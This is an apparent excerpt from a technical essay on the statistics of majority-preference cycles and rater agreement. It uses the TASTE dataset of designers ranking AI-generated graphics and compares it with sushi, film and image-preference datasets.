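| A single order from best to worst | 0 | 24 | 0.790 |
| A winner above a loop of three | 1 | 8 | 0.072 |
| A loser below a loop of three | 1 | 8 | 0.072 |
| A loop through all four | 2 | 24 | 0.067 |

The two middle rows have equal chances because reversing every ranking changes one kind of pattern into the other, and a reversed ranking is as likely as the original. The other figures follow from the expected number of cyclic triples, 0.278, and the chance of at least one, 0.2104. The chance of a loop through all four is the difference between these two numbers, 0.067.

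Cyclic triples also cluster. If A, B and C form a cycle, the chance that another triple does too is about 49%, compared with 19% if the triples were independent.

### Raters who toss a coin for each pair

A random rater can also toss a coin for each of the six pairs, so the choices need not fit any ranking. On an odd-sized panel of such raters, each pair's majority is equally likely to go either way, independently of the other pairs. Mathematicians call the resulting pattern of majority preferences a random tournament. All 64 possible patterns are equally likely, and 40 of them contain a cycle, so the cycle rate is 40/64, or 0.625, for any odd panel size.

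That is three times the rate for random rankings. Half of all prompts would have no overall winner, against 14% for random rankings.

Cycles are rarer under random ranking because each rater is consistent. Of the six rankings of A, B and C, three put A above B, and two of those three also put A above C. A poster that wins one majority vote is therefore more likely to win the next, which pushes the results towards a single order. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud gave a formula in 1952 that shows the size of the effect. With very many raters and three items, the chance of a cycle is

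1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

The 1/4 is the probability of a cycle if a fair coin toss decided each of the three pairwise comparisons, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The 1/3 is the correlation between a rater's preference for A over B and the same rater's preference for A over C.

Choosing the wrong baseline can reverse a conclusion. Over 80 prompts, coin-tossers would produce 50 cyclic prompts on average and random rankers about 17. If an analyst tested the random rankers against the coin-tossing baseline, their count would be more than seven standard deviations below the expected value, and they would look remarkably coherent. If the analyst tested coin-tossers against the ranking baseline, they would have so many cycles that they would not seem to be guessing.

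The right baseline depends on both how researchers collect the choices and how they process them. *TASTE* used a Bradley–Terry model to turn each designer's six pairwise choices into a ranking. If a designer clicks at random and the conversion treats all posters alike, each of the 24 rankings is equally likely. The 0.211 baseline therefore applies whether designers click at random or pick rankings at random.

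Ties could break that symmetry. When each pair appears once, a Bradley–Terry model orders the posters by their number of wins, and a circular triad always leaves at least two posters tied. If the software lists tied posters alphabetically, a random clicker will rank A above B five times in eight. This sorting rule would create apparent agreement between two random clickers, with an expected tau of (5/8 − 3/8)² = 0.0625, more than three standard deviations above zero over 80 prompts.

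That did not happen in *TASTE*, because the released data contain no circular triads to cause such ties. This is surprising, because random clicking on all six pairs would have left a circular triad in about 2,250 of the dataset's 3,600 sets of choices. Even people with real preferences usually produce a few. In a survey Gehrlein describes, 19 of 154 young people gave circular answers when comparing 15 pairs of leisure activities. The designers in *TASTE* may have been unusually consistent, or the collection software or later processing may have removed inconsistent choices.

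### Testing a cycle rate

A prompt either has a cycle or doesn't, and random rankings on different prompts are independent. The number of cyclic prompts therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 80 tosses of a coin that lands heads 21.1% of the time. The chance of exactly k cyclic prompts is

P(k) = C(80, k) × 0.211^k × 0.789^(80 − k)

where C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 80. The average is 80 × 0.211, or about 17, and the standard deviation is √(80 × 0.211 × 0.789), or about 3.6. Because each prompt contributes only one yes-or-no result, this test avoids the problem of linked votes that affects the histogram of majority probability.

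Zhu and colleagues used a two-sided test, which counts surprising results in either direction. Suppose a panel has nine cyclic prompts. Random rankers would produce nine or fewer with probability 0.017. Counts of 26 or more are each less likely than a count of nine, and together they have probability 0.012. The p-value is the sum of these two probabilities, about 0.028. Ten cyclic prompts would give a p-value of 0.07. On the high side, 25 is the smallest count with a p-value below 0.05. The test therefore rejects the null at the 0.05 level only if a panel's cycle rate is at most 0.11 or at least 0.31.

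The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when the null is false. With 80 prompts it is low unless the panel's true cycle rate is far from chance:

| True cycle rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 82% |
| 0.10 | 72% |
| 0.15 | 22% |
| 0.211 (random ranking) | 4% |
| 0.30 | 45% |
| 0.35 | 79% |

The test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference from chance only if the true cycle rate is less than half the chance rate, or about two-thirds above it. A panel with a true rate of 0.15 produces nearly 30% fewer cycles than random rankers, but the test would miss this difference in almost four out of five studies. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 325 prompts.

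A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence on whether the cycle rate differs from chance. If 12 of 80 prompts have cycles, the observed rate is 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.24. That interval includes the random-rater rate, but also rates less than half as high. Reporting the interval shows this uncertainty, which the p-value alone does not.

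The test of average T is much more sensitive than the cycle test and can detect an average of only 0.03 over the same 80 prompts. The cycle test records only whether the five rankings produce a cycle and ignores the size of each majority.

The binomial test also does not identify why the cycle rate is low or high. Sauermann shows that some distributions of opinion produce more cycles than the impartial culture does, so a panel can exceed the random-rater rate without any rater guessing.

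### Even-sized panels and missing answers

With an even number of raters, votes can tie, and the analyst has to decide whether a cycle may include a tie. If every step needs a strict majority, cycles become very rare. Four raters can't produce a strict cycle of three outputs, because the three steps would need three votes each, or nine in total, and four raters can supply at most eight, two each. Six raters can produce one only if two of them hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or two hold each of the reversed rankings. That happens in 180 of 46,656 cases, or 0.4%, compared with 6.9% for five raters.

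An analyst who used the five-rater baseline for a panel of six would find far fewer cycles than expected and might conclude that the raters were unusually coherent. Missing answers cause the same problem. If one of five designers skips a prompt, the remaining four can't form a strict loop of three, so every skipped prompt lowers the cycle rate regardless of how the designers rank the outputs.

An analyst who checks only triples can also miss a cycle when there are ties. If four raters rank the posters ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3–1. But A ties with C, and B ties with D, so no three posters form a strict cycle.

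Cycles are more common when ties count as steps in a cycle. Gehrlein describes Niemi's study of university elections, which treated candidates a voter left unranked as tied for last. Among 18 elections with six or fewer candidates, one had a strict cycle and three more had cycles that involved ties.

With an even panel, the researcher must also decide whether a winner has to beat every other item or only go unbeaten. Adding a sixth rater to a panel of five makes it more likely that some item goes unbeaten, because an item can now draw instead of losing, but less likely that some item beats every other. An odd panel avoids these choices. If the panel is even or some answers are missing, the researcher can simulate random rankings with the same panel sizes, missing answers and rule for ties, then compare the real cycle rate with the simulated one.

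### Which cycles to count

Researchers can count cyclic triples, prompts with at least one cycle, or prompts with no overall winner. For five random rankers and four outputs, these counts have different baselines:

| What the analyst counts | Average per prompt | Expected over 80 prompts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triples | 0.278 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Prompts with a cycle | 0.210 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
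| Prompts with no overall winner | 0.139 | 11.1 | 3.1 |

With four outputs per prompt, the expected number of prompts with no overall winner is exactly half the expected number of cyclic triples. A loop through all four outputs has two cyclic triples and no winner. The other two cyclic patterns, a winner above a loop of three and a loser below a loop of three, each have one cyclic triple. These two patterns are equally common and only the second lacks a winner, so together they also average two cyclic triples for every prompt without a winner.

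The best count depends on how the developer will use the labels. A developer who wants only the best of four posters can count just the prompts with no overall winner, since a loop among the other three doesn't affect the choice. Those loops do matter when training a reward model on all six majority preferences, because no set of scores will fit them. Counting cyclic triples gives slightly more detail, because it distinguishes a loop of three from a loop through all four.

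Eighty prompts contain 320 triples, but cyclic triples cluster, so their count varies more than it would if the triples were independent. Treating the triples as 320 separate observations would understate the standard deviation of that count by about 12%.

The number of cyclic prompts is the most sensitive of the three counts to a general fall in cycles. If every cyclic pattern became half as common, it would fall 2.3 standard deviations below chance, compared with 2.1 for the number of cyclic triples and 1.8 for the number of prompts without a winner.

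In real data, counting every cycle can give a much higher rate than counting only the cases with no overall winner. In an experiment that Gehrlein describes, Jamison had students rank presidential candidates, soups and European cities, then drew small panels and short lists of items from their answers. Across panel sizes and lists, the share of panels with no overall winner generally ranged from 2% to 15%, while the share with any cycle ranged from 2% to 40%.

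## What did the tests find for designers ranking AI-generated graphics?

On all nine criteria in *TASTE*, the designers agreed slightly more than random raters would. Two designers on the same panel put a pair of images in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their majority preferences contained a cycle on about 12% of prompts, a little over half the rate for random rankings.

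### How the designers made their choices

Zhu and colleagues recruited ten graphic designers through Contra, a professional network for creative workers, and divided them at random into two panels of five. The designers had between 4 and 10 years of experience, lived in eight countries and worked mainly in English. They earned about $90 an hour.

The prompts came from LICA, a dataset of layered graphic designs. Each entry has separate texts on the design's purpose and audience, its layout and contents, and its style. The Aesthetics panel read the purpose and style texts, and the Descriptions panel read the purpose and layout texts. For a bakery flyer, for example, the Aesthetics panel might read that the design should feel warm and hand-drawn, and the Descriptions panel might read that a headline should sit above a photograph of bread.

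Four image generators, FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, each made one image per prompt. The researchers hid the generators' names from the designers. The criteria came from pilot interviews with designers from the same pool. Both panels had a criterion called typography, but they judged different things. The Aesthetics panel judged the craft of the lettering, such as font choice and spacing, while the Descriptions panel judged whether the words requested in the prompt appeared and were spelled correctly.

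Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so a designer on the Aesthetics panel worked through 400 prompts and one on the Descriptions panel through 320. Zhu and colleagues put the total time, including learning the task, at 16 hours for a designer on the Aesthetics panel and 13 hours for one on the Descriptions panel. That is about 2.4 minutes per prompt, or roughly 20 seconds per choice after reading the prompt.

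### Agreement on each criterion

The first, second and fourth columns of figures below come from Zhu and colleagues. The other two are calculated from their results and show the majority probability minus its true chance value of 0.6875, and the number of cyclic prompts out of 80.

| Panel and criterion | Mean tau | Majority probability | Excess over chance | Cycle rate | Cyclic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
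| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 0.744 | 0.057 | 0.150 | 12 |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 0.737 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 10 |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 0.734 | 0.047 | 0.087 | 7 |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 0.103 | 0.723 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 11 |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 0.733 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 6 |
| Descriptions: overall preference | 0.163 | 0.745 | 0.058 | 0.150 | 12 |
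| Descriptions: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 0.741 | 0.054 | 0.113 | 9 |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.150 | 12 |
| Descriptions: typography | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 5 |

Agreement was weakest for colour harmony, with a mean tau of 0.103. If the rankings were random, the mean tau over 80 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.017, so the colour harmony result is about six standard errors above chance. The result for prompt-specified typography is about thirteen above. These distances are calculated from the paper's averages, not reported in it, and they leave no real doubt that the rankings depended on something the designers shared.

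The tests reject the random-rater null for every criterion, but the paper is inconsistent about the details. According to its text, every criterion gives a p-value below 10^-10 on either the histogram of T or that of majority probability, and most do so on both. According to a table caption, every criterion does so on both. The published averages are enough to check the result for majority probability. Mean tau and majority probability weight the vote splits differently, so together they determine how many votes of each kind there were. For colour harmony, they imply about 68 unanimous votes out of 480, when random raters would average 30. The resulting chi-squared total is about 57, which gives a p-value well below 10^-10. The rough correction for linked votes raises it to a few in a billion.

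The wrong chance mean matters more for judging how strong the agreement is. Replacing the paper's 0.625 with 0.6875 cuts the excess over chance from 0.098 to 0.036 for colour harmony, and from 0.142 to 0.080 for prompt-specified typography. A panel unanimous on every pair would score 0.3125 above chance, so these designers reached between 11% and 25% of the maximum possible excess.

### Which differences between criteria are real?

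The mean tau for prompt-specified typography is more than twice that for colour harmony. Zhu and colleagues suggest that typography and layout have clearer rules than colour or mood, which would make designers agree more about them. The low score for aesthetic typography, 0.119, does not fit this explanation well, because professional rules of lettering should help most there. A simpler explanation is that missing or misspelled words are easy to see. If so, agreement on prompt-specified typography may fall as image generators get better at rendering text.

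Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Comparing two criteria requires the standard error of real rankings, which is larger than that of random ones because agreement varies from prompt to prompt. The paper doesn't report it, but the vote splits allow a rough estimate of 0.023 per criterion. Two criteria would then need to differ by about 0.065 for the gap to look like more than chance. Prompt-specified typography differs from most of the other criteria by at least that much. The only other pair with a large enough gap is spatial accuracy and colour harmony.

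The two panels are also hard to compare. The average tau is 0.178 for the four Descriptions criteria and 0.131 for the five Aesthetics criteria, but the panels had different designers, read different prompt texts and judged different qualities. Both panels judged overall preference, and their results were almost the same, at 0.159 and 0.163, which suggests that the designers themselves were not the main cause of the difference.

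On the Aesthetics panel, overall preference had the highest mean tau of the five criteria, while the four specific qualities averaged 0.124. If designers agreed about each quality and disagreed mainly about how much each one matters, as in the earlier example of lettering and colour, agreement should have been higher on the specific qualities. The gap could be due to chance, and the prompts were different, so it doesn't show that specific questions reduce agreement. But it gives no support to the idea that asking for an overall preference hid strong agreement on each quality. On the Descriptions panel, agreement was higher than for overall preference on two of the three specific criteria and lower on the other.

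The designers agreed no better on a more factual question, whether an image contained hallucinations. While judging overall preference, they also marked each image as having no hallucination, a minor one (an element related to the prompt but different from what it intended) or a major one (anything unrelated to the prompt). Zhu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.141 for one panel's marks and 0.165 for the other's, compared with about 0.19 for the same panels' rankings. Some designers were stricter than others. The share of images that a designer marked as having major hallucinations ranged from 3% to 26%. Such differences in strictness don't affect rankings, because every designer has to use each rank exactly once.

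### Cycles on 84 of 720 prompts

All nine cycle rates are below the 0.211 expected from random rankings. Zhu and colleagues tested each criterion separately, and four differed significantly from chance at the 0.05 level: prompt-specified typography (p = 0.0005), aesthetic typography (p = 0.001), visual hierarchy (p = 0.006) and colour accuracy (p = 0.028).

The gap between the four criteria that passed and the five that failed is small. Colour accuracy passed with nine cyclic prompts, only one fewer than mood and tone, which failed. The researchers also corrected for multiple testing in the tests of agreement but not in the nine cycle tests. The usual correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would lower the threshold to 0.0056, and only the two typography criteria meet it.

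Combining the criteria gives a much clearer result. Multiplying each published rate by 80 gives the number of cyclic prompts, and the nine counts add up to 84 out of 720. Random rankings would average about 152 cycles, with a standard deviation of 11, so the observed count is six standard deviations below that average. Random rankings would produce so few cycles less than once in a billion tries. This calculation is valid even though the same five designers judged several criteria, because all rankings are independent under the null hypothesis.

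The pooled cycle rate is 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.14 if the prompts are independent. Cycles were clearly rarer than expected by chance, but they still appeared on roughly one prompt in nine.

There is little evidence that some criteria produce more cycles than others. If every criterion had the same true rate of 0.117, sampling alone would make the nine counts vary at least this much about half the time. The tests for typography and spatial accuracy differed in significance, but that doesn't show that majority preferences are coherent for the first and incoherent for the second. Across the nine criteria, cycle rate is also almost uncorrelated with mean tau (about −0.13). Spatial accuracy, for example, has the second-highest agreement but ties for the most cycles.

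The pooled count shows only that the panels' majorities were more coherent than those of random rankers. Zhu and colleagues also conclude from the low rates that there were no rival factions among the designers, which the count does not establish.

### Designers compared with judges of sushi, films and photo-style images

Zhu and colleagues computed the same statistics for three existing datasets to put the designers' agreement in context. None of these datasets has five raters and four items per prompt, so the researchers reduced them to that size.

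The sushi dataset contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi by about 5,000 people. The researchers made 20,000 small panels from it, each by drawing five people and four kinds of sushi and keeping only the order in which each person had placed those four. For example, someone who had ranked salmon second, tuna third, eel sixth and egg ninth would count as ranking them first to fourth.

MovieLens contains film ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. From the 100 films with the most ratings, the researchers drew 24,000 panels, each made up of four films and five people whose ratings overlapped enough, and converted the ratings to ranks.

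HPSv2 contains preferences among photo-style AI images. Its test set has 400 prompts, each with images from nine generators, and the same ten people ranked the images for every prompt. The researchers kept the four generators with the best average ranks and formed another 20,000 panels by drawing five of the ten raters for each.

| Dataset | Mean tau | Majority probability | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
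| Random rankings | 0 | 0.6875 | 0.211 |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 0.739 | 0.107 |
| *TASTE*, all nine criteria | 0.152 | 0.742 | 0.117 |
| MovieLens | 0.216 | 0.764 | 0.146 |
| HPSv2, best four generators | 0.302 | 0.790 | 0.060 |

The *TASTE* row averages the published results, and the first row uses the corrected chance mean. On all three statistics, agreement among designers judging graphics is very similar to agreement among people ranking sushi. The designers agree less than people rating films and, measured by tau, about half as much as people judging photo-style images.

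The paper says that the designers are closer to the film raters and agree at roughly the same rate. It bases this on the median T, which is 0.133 for sushi, 0.200 for films, and between 0.067 and 0.200 for the nine design criteria. But T can only move in steps of 1/15 (about 0.067), so the sushi and film medians are just one step apart. Mean tau separates the datasets better, and on that measure only prompt-specified typography reaches the film average. The paper also says that the five Aesthetics criteria fall below the sushi average, but its own table shows two of them, overall preference and mood and tone, above it.

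How the researchers cut down the datasets affects how much agreement they found. People agree more easily when the items differ widely in quality. In HPSv2, the fifth-best generator's average rank was more than two places behind the fourth's, so keeping it would have added easy choices and raised agreement. Removing the weaker generators made the comparison fairer to the designers, but it is still inexact because nobody knows whether the four generators in *TASTE* were closer in quality than the four from HPSv2, or than four kinds of sushi drawn at random.

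The film data also have a problem with ties. A person who rates four films on a five-point scale will usually give at least two of them the same score, and would do so at least 81% of the time if the ratings for different films were independent. The researchers converted the ratings into a strict order from 1 to 4 but don't explain how they broke the ties. Breaking them at random would lower tau, while using the same fixed order of films for every rater would raise it.

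The comparison also contains less information than the large numbers of panels suggest. Ten kinds of sushi can form only 210 different sets of four, and all 20,000 HPSv2 panels reuse the same 400 prompts and ten raters.

Zhu and colleagues also mention DesignPref, a dataset in which 20 designers compared user-interface designs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. That is slightly higher than the 0.19 for overall preference in *TASTE*, but both are low, so weak agreement among designers is apparently not limited to these ten people.

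### What the data can't show

The standard errors above show how much the results might vary if the same designers judged new prompts, but not how much they might vary with different designers. Each panel had only five members, all from one platform, and another five might agree noticeably more or less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data provide little information about other cultures or languages.

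Each criterion also had its own prompts, so nobody can check whether a panel's overall preference followed from its views on specific qualities such as typography and colour.

The statistics also don't show why the designers disagreed, because a 3–2 vote looks the same whether two designers had different tastes or clicked carelessly. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between creative professionals reflects real differences in taste and that researchers shouldn't treat it as measurement error. Two of them also worked on *TASTE*, and the earlier research influenced how the *TASTE* team set up its panels.

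According to the instructions given to the designers, each would receive an equal number of prompts with a style text and prompts with a layout text. But according to the rest of the paper, each panel received only one type. The instructions may be left over from an earlier plan, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

### The missing circular choices

The released data contain no circular triads, which is more puzzling because even a very low error rate should have produced some. Suppose a designer firmly ranks four images A, B, C, D but clicks on the wrong one 1% of the time. A wrong click between neighbours, such as A and B, only swaps them, but a wrong click on any of the other three pairs creates a circular triad. For example, a designer who accidentally picks C over A has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. At that error rate, about 100 of the 3,600 sets of choices would contain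 a circular triad. Designers who made a choice every 20 seconds for many hours would have needed a far lower error rate to produce none.

The paper describes the procedure in two ways that may be incompatible. In one passage, every designer judges all six pairs, but in another, designers continued "until their ranking was settled". If the software stopped as soon as the answers implied an order, a designer who picked A over B and B over C would never have been asked to compare A with C, and so could not have created a loop by picking C over A.

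Contra's *Methodology*, which describes its public arena for comparing AI models, shows how such a procedure can work. A person judges six "battles" between four models, and the results are used to rank the models from first to fourth. In the page's example, A meets B twice and never meets C, so the system has to infer that A is better than C. The example also ranks C above D, although D must have beaten C to reach the match between the winners. Neither source says that *TASTE* used this bracket, and its six judgements per prompt match the number of different pairs. The researchers could also have reconstructed the released choices from the final rankings, which would remove every loop. A record of the original clicks, in order, would show which explanation is right.

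Whether designers made circular choices affects how far to trust the agreement results, because breaking the resulting ties in a fixed order could have created some of the agreement. But even if designers had clicked at random, this tie-breaking would have given a mean tau of only about 0.0625, and all nine criteria are higher. Colour harmony is higher by only a little over two standard errors, but the average across criteria, 0.152, is far too high for tie-breaking to explain.

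The position of the images could matter too. Contra randomises left and right positions in its arena, but the description of the *TASTE* interface doesn't mention randomising them. If positions weren't randomised, a shared habit of clicking on the left could look like agreement. If the generators were always in the same order from left to right, a designer who clicked only on the left would produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

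## Do few cycles rule out rival factions among the raters?

A small number of cycles does not rule out factions. Two camps with opposite tastes may never produce a cycle, because on a panel of five one camp always has at least three members and wins every vote.

Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about *TASTE*, that the evidence "rules out the random-rater and factional hypotheses for every criterion". They considered three explanations for weak agreement: the designers might rank at random, share an ordering but depart from it through individual noise, or belong to factions with incompatible tastes. Mean tau and majority probability count against random ranking, but a shared ordering and factions can both produce a modest positive tau. The researchers therefore used the cycle rate to distinguish these two. They argued that a weak shared ordering pushes the rate below the 0.211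 expected from random rankings, while factions with consistent but unrelated rankings push it above. All nine criteria had rates below 0.211.

Their claim about shared orderings is correct, but their claim about factions is true only of factions arranged in a particular way.

### The Mallows model of a shared ordering

The standard model of a shared ordering with noise is the Mallows model. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, trace the idea to Condorcet, who treated votes as imperfect readings of a true ranking. In their description, a rater compares every pair of items and orders each pair as the true ranking does with probability p, which is above one half. If the answers contain a loop, the rater discards them all and starts again. The probability of ending up with a particular ranking is

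P(ranking) = φ^d / Z, where φ = (1 − p)/p

Here d is the number of pairs that the ranking orders differently from the true one, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the true ranking is ABCD and p is 2/3, so φ is 1/2. Each pair in the wrong order then halves a ranking's probability. A rater gives ABCD about 20% of the time, each of the three rankings with one wrong pair about 10% of the time, and the reverse, DCBA, only 0.3% of the time. Raters get distant pairs right more often than close ones, putting A above B two-thirds of the time but A above D 84% of the time.

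The "true" ranking can be the designers' shared taste rather than a fact about quality. When p is one half, all 24 rankings are equally likely and the model becomes the random-rater null. As p rises, the majority matches the shared ordering on more pairs, so cycles become rarer. A panel with p = 0.634 would have a mean tau of 0.152, matching the average across the nine *TASTE* criteria.

### Factions that produce no cycles

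Three panels from earlier examples and a new one, the third, show how factions affect cycles when every member of a faction gives exactly the same ranking:

| Factions | Mean tau | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Three ABCD, two CBAD | 0.4 | A, B, C, D, with no cycle |
| Three ABCD, two DCBA | −0.2 | A, B, C, D, with no cycle |
| Two ABCD, two DCBA, one BACD | −0.2 | B, A, C, D, with no cycle |
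| Two ABCD, two BCAD, one CABD | 0.467 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A; all beat D |

On the first two panels, the three designers who rank the posters ABCD outvote the other two on every pair. The majority preferences therefore match ABCD, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The same is true whenever one faction has a majority, however strongly the others disagree. If an odd-sized panel has only two factions, one of them always has a majority.

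The first panel also fits Zhu and colleagues' description of factions as "mutually orthogonal". The rankings ABCD and CBAD agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so the tau between them is 0.

Even three factions need not produce a cycle. On the third panel, two camps of equal size vote in opposite ways on every pair, so the fifth designer decides every vote and the majority preferences match that designer's ranking.

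The fourth panel does produce a cycle because its three factions hold rotated versions of the same order, ABC, BCA and CAB, and none has a majority. This arrangement is unusual. If factions of two, two and one each choose a ranking at random, the panel gives the same majorities as three independent raters would, because any two factions together have at least three votes. Three random raters average 0.222 cyclic triples per prompt, compared with 0.278 for five. Factions with unrelated rankings would therefore lower the average number of cyclic triples.

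### Noisy factions can look like a shared ordering

Members of a real faction would not all give identical rankings, and this noise can create cycles that the factions alone would not. To see how much this noise matters, suppose three designers follow a Mallows model centred on ABCD and the other two follow one centred on CBAD, with p = 0.70 for all five. The panel's mean tau is also 0.152. The table compares this panel with the single shared ordering described earlier, using figures from the Mallows formula for both.

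| | One shared ordering | Two factions | *TASTE* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tau | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Unanimous votes | 16.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| 4–1 votes | 37.8% | 34.6% | 36.1% |
| 3–2 votes | 45.5% | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| Majority probability | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| Cyclic triples per prompt | 0.123 | 0.126 | not published |
| Cycle rate | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.117 |

The cycle rates for the two models are ranges because a prompt with a cycle can have one or two cyclic triples. Both ranges lie well below 0.211, and the *TASTE* rate falls within both, so it doesn't distinguish the models. The vote splits don't either, because the *TASTE* figures fall between those of the two models. All three statistics would look almost the same whether the designers shared one ordering or belonged to these two factions.

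This example shows that a below-chance cycle rate can't rule out two factions among the *TASTE* designers. It doesn't show that the factions exist, because the choice of rankings was arbitrary and the calculation applies one model to nine different criteria.

### Most departures from random ranking reduce cycles

Voting theorists have a more general explanation for why so many different panels have few cycles. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three items and an unlimited number of raters, random ranking gives the highest chance of a cycle, about 0.088. Their theorem allows raters to declare ties, and it assumes that the majority preferences in the population the raters come from are not themselves cyclic.

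The proof first shows that if the population favours one item over another on any pair, however slightly, a large enough sample will almost never contain a cycle. Cycles therefore remain possible only in populations that are evenly divided on all three pairs. The proof then shows that, among these populations, the chance of a cycle is highest when all six rankings are equally common.

Raters drawn from a population split equally between the rankings ABC and CBA never produce a cycle, because whichever camp is larger in the sample, even by one rater, decides every pairwise majority. Such factions depart from random ranking and, like most departures from it, make cycles rarer.

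The theorem does not apply directly to *TASTE*, which has four items and five raters. Tsetlin and colleagues only conjectured that it extends to more than three items, and they showed that it fails for any fixed number of raters. Suppose 52% of a population rank three posters ABC, 24% rank them BCA and 24% rank them CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the last majority is only 52 to 48. Five raters drawn from this population would produce a cycle about 28% of the time, four times the rate for random rankings. So a panel of five can be more likely to produce a cycle than chance would predict, even if the population has none.

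List (2001) showed in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* that, with three items, an arbitrarily small but systematic departure from random ranking in the population typically makes the probability of a cycle approach 0 as the number of raters grows. For example, it is enough for ABC to be slightly more common than the other rankings and CAB slightly less common.

Less often, a lean drives the chance of a cycle to 1. This happens if ABC, BCA and CAB are all more common than their reverses, or all less common, and the gap between each ranking and its reverse is smaller than the other two gaps combined. List argued that these conditions are harder to meet, and that the rarity of cycles in real votes suggests they are also met less often.

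On a panel of five, a very slight lean would hardly change the cycle rate. The fall from 0.211 to 0.117 in *TASTE* therefore reflects a substantial departure from random ranking, but the low rate doesn't show what kind of departure it is.

A high cycle rate would not prove there were factions either. Elkind and Shah point out that when people compare items on several qualities, their preferences can be cyclic. If poster A beats B on two of three qualities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, designers who all prefer the poster that wins on more qualities would share the same cyclic preference.

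### Comparing designers two at a time

The most direct way to look for factions is to calculate the average tau for each pair of designers and see whether the values form blocks. In the two-faction example, the average tau would be 0.31 for two designers from the same faction and 0.05 for two from different factions. Under random ranking, a pair's average over 80 prompts has a standard error of about 0.055. Combining the Aesthetics panel's 400 prompts would reduce it to about 0.025, so these blocks would be easy to see.

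Zhu and colleagues calculated these averages for each criterion but reported only which pairs agreed most and least. On the Aesthetics panel, one designer was in the pair with the lowest tau on all five criteria and never in the pair with the highest. On the Descriptions panel, one designer was in the lowest pair on three of the four criteria. The researchers interpreted this as one low-agreement rater on each panel, who increases disagreement without forming a faction. They suggested giving such designers less weight in training or collecting a second round of labels, but not excluding them.

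The evidence for an outlier is stronger on the Aesthetics panel than on Descriptions. If the lowest pair on each criterion were picked at random from the ten pairs of designers, some designer would appear in all five lowest pairs on Aesthetics only about 5% of the time. On Descriptions, some designer would appear in at least three of the four lowest pairs about 75% of the time, so that result is not surprising by itself.

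The paper's chart shows each designer's average tau with the other four, which could hide factions. In the two-faction example, the three designers in the larger faction would average 0.18 and the two in the smaller one 0.11. The chart would show that two designers had somewhat low agreement, but not that they agreed with each other. A low average also doesn't show whether a designer has unusual taste or clicks carelessly. A careless designer's tau with every colleague would be near zero, while a designer with opposite tastes would have negative values.

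Averages over many prompts would also miss factions whose members change with the type of prompt. Two designers might agree on minimalist posters but disagree on ornate ones. Finding such factions would require grouping the prompts by style first.

### Fitting two rankings instead of one

Researchers can also test whether two reference rankings describe a panel much better than one. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure for this because the usual agreement measures can't distinguish two opposed camps from a full range of opinion. The paper's agreement index, which averages the winning margins over all pairs, is 0 both when half the voters hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse, and when every possible ranking is equally common.

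Their polarization index measures how much better two rankings fit the votes than one. The analyst first finds the single ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement for each pair that a voter orders differently. The analyst then finds the two rankings that give the fewest disagreements when each voter is matched to the closer one. The index is the reduction in disagreements divided by half the largest possible number of disagreements, so it runs from 0 to 1.

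ABCD is the best single ranking for both the jazz panel from the first example and the panel with factions, where three raters gave ABCD and two gave CBAD. It leaves six disagreements in each panel. Adding a second ranking removes all six for the panel with factions, which gives an index of 12/30, or 0.4. It removes only three for the jazz panel, which gives 0.2.

An index of 0.2 doesn't mean the jazz panel has factions, because two rankings will nearly always fit five raters better than one. Even in a large electorate where every ranking of eight candidates was equally common, the index was 0.232. Faliszewski and colleagues tested their measures on elections with 96 voters, so a researcher using the index on panels of five would have to compare the result with simulated panels whose raters share one ordering.

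Later work builds on this approach. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) compares how much disagreement remains with one, two, three or more reference rankings, which could show whether adding a third camp improves the fit. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) adapts the index to voters who approve items instead of ranking them.

### Mallows mixtures and the sushi data

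A mixture of Mallows models turns this comparison into a statistical model in which each rater belongs to one of several groups, each with its own reference ranking. Some simulations in *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on voting methods, use a Mallows model with two reference rankings, one the exact reverse of the other.

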